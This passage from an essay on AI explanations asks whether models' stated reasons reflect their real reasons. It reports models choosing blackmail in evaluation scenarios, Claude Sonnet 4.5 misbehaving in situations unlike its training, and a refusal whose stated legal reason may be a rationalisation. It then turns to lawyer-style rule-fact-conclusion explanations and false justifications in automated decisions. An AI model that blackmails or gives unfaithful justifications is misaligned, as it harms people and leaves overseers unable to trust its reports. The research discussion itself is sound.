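Training on good reasons can improve a model's behaviour even if the reason it gives for an answer did not produce that answer. Kutasov and colleagues' training examples contained explanations addressed to the user, with the model's private reasoning turned off. They recognise that a model might learn to recite the constitution without internalising it. As evidence against this, they report that models that remembered the constitution better also answered open questions about their values better and chose blackmail less often. But the models had received different amounts and kinds of training on documents about the constitution, and this training could have improved their memory and their behaviour separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even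 in Claude Opus 4.5.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies weaker models fine-tuned on stronger models' reasoning about safety policies. It attributes their remaining unsafe behaviour to their base models. If so, a model can learn to reason from a policy and still keep some of its base model's unsafe behaviour.

A more direct test changes the facts that the stated reason mentions. In the cipher example, o1's stated reason for refusing was that the user wanted to avoid the police. A tester could remove that wish and ask only how to take payments for a lawful porn site, and could also keep the wish but replace the porn site with a bakery. If the stated reason was the real one, the model should help with the first request and refuse the second. If it does the opposite, it was reacting to the subject of the site, and its remarks about the law were a rationalisation.

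Developers can also train models for agreement between their stated principles and their behaviour. In one experiment, *Self-CTRL* used reinforcement learning to reward this agreement, with 756 examples from eight of ten categories of request. Agreement also improved in the two categories left out of training and for principles the models had not seen. The training can change the stated principles, the behaviour or both.

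The real reason for an answer can matter even when the answer is justified, because the causes of a decision are better evidence of what a system will do next than a justification of that one decision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone runs into a burning house to save a child, but only because they expect a reward. The rescue is right, yet the same person might do nothing if nobody offered a reward. Anthropic had a comparable problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it trained on scenarios similar to its blackmail test. The model hardly ever chose blackmail, but according to Kutasov and colleagues it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

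### Reasons that people can dispute

A person who wants to challenge a decision needs reasons they can dispute. Iatrou (2022), in *A normative model of explanation for binary classification legal AI*, argues that AI used in legal practice should explain its output as lawyers do, with a general rule, a particular fact and a conclusion. For example, anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a year must pay tax there on their worldwide income; Alice has lived there that long, so she must pay. Explaining the loan refusal in this form gives the applicant several possible objections.

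| Part of the explanation | In the loan example | A possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Refuse if income plus savings is below 80 | The threshold is unlawful or unreasonable |
| Fact | Income is 40 and savings are 30 | Savings are really 40 |
| Conclusion | Refuse the loan | The rule has an exception for this case |

Most law cannot have an equivalent of the proof checkers used in mathematics. Iatrou points out that legal experts have to decide whether a fact falls under a legal concept, and that concepts such as dignity have no agreed list of criteria. Even a mistaken court judgement is binding unless another court with the authority to overturn it does so. The opportunity to object therefore matters more in law than in mathematics, where anyone can check a theorem again.

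Iatrou claims that machine learning cannot provide even a minimal explanation of this kind, whereas programs built from explicit rules can provide a full one. Iatrou proposes using causal graphs to connect the rules and facts to the conclusion. The claim about machine learning seems too strong for language models, which can easily write an argument with a rule, a fact and a conclusion. It is harder to establish that the argument describes how the model decided. Decisions by models that rely on judgement may also be harder to challenge. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules make violations easier to identify, and that relying on judgement gives up some of this advantage to handle unexpected cases better.

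Babic and colleagues would not require a justification for every automated decision. They consider justifying each trade in high-speed finance pointless, but justifying decisions about scarce medical care especially important. For many decisions in between, they suggest that people could apply for a justification. They value justifications partly as a check on power, because a decision maker who has to give a reason exposes that reason to criticism.

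They accept, however, that a decision maker can give a false justification. Suppose the lender cites the threshold of 80, but its software refused the applicant because of their postcode. The applicant could spend months disputing the threshold while nobody examined the use of postcodes. The EU court's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* addresses this danger by requiring a company to explain the procedure it actually applied.
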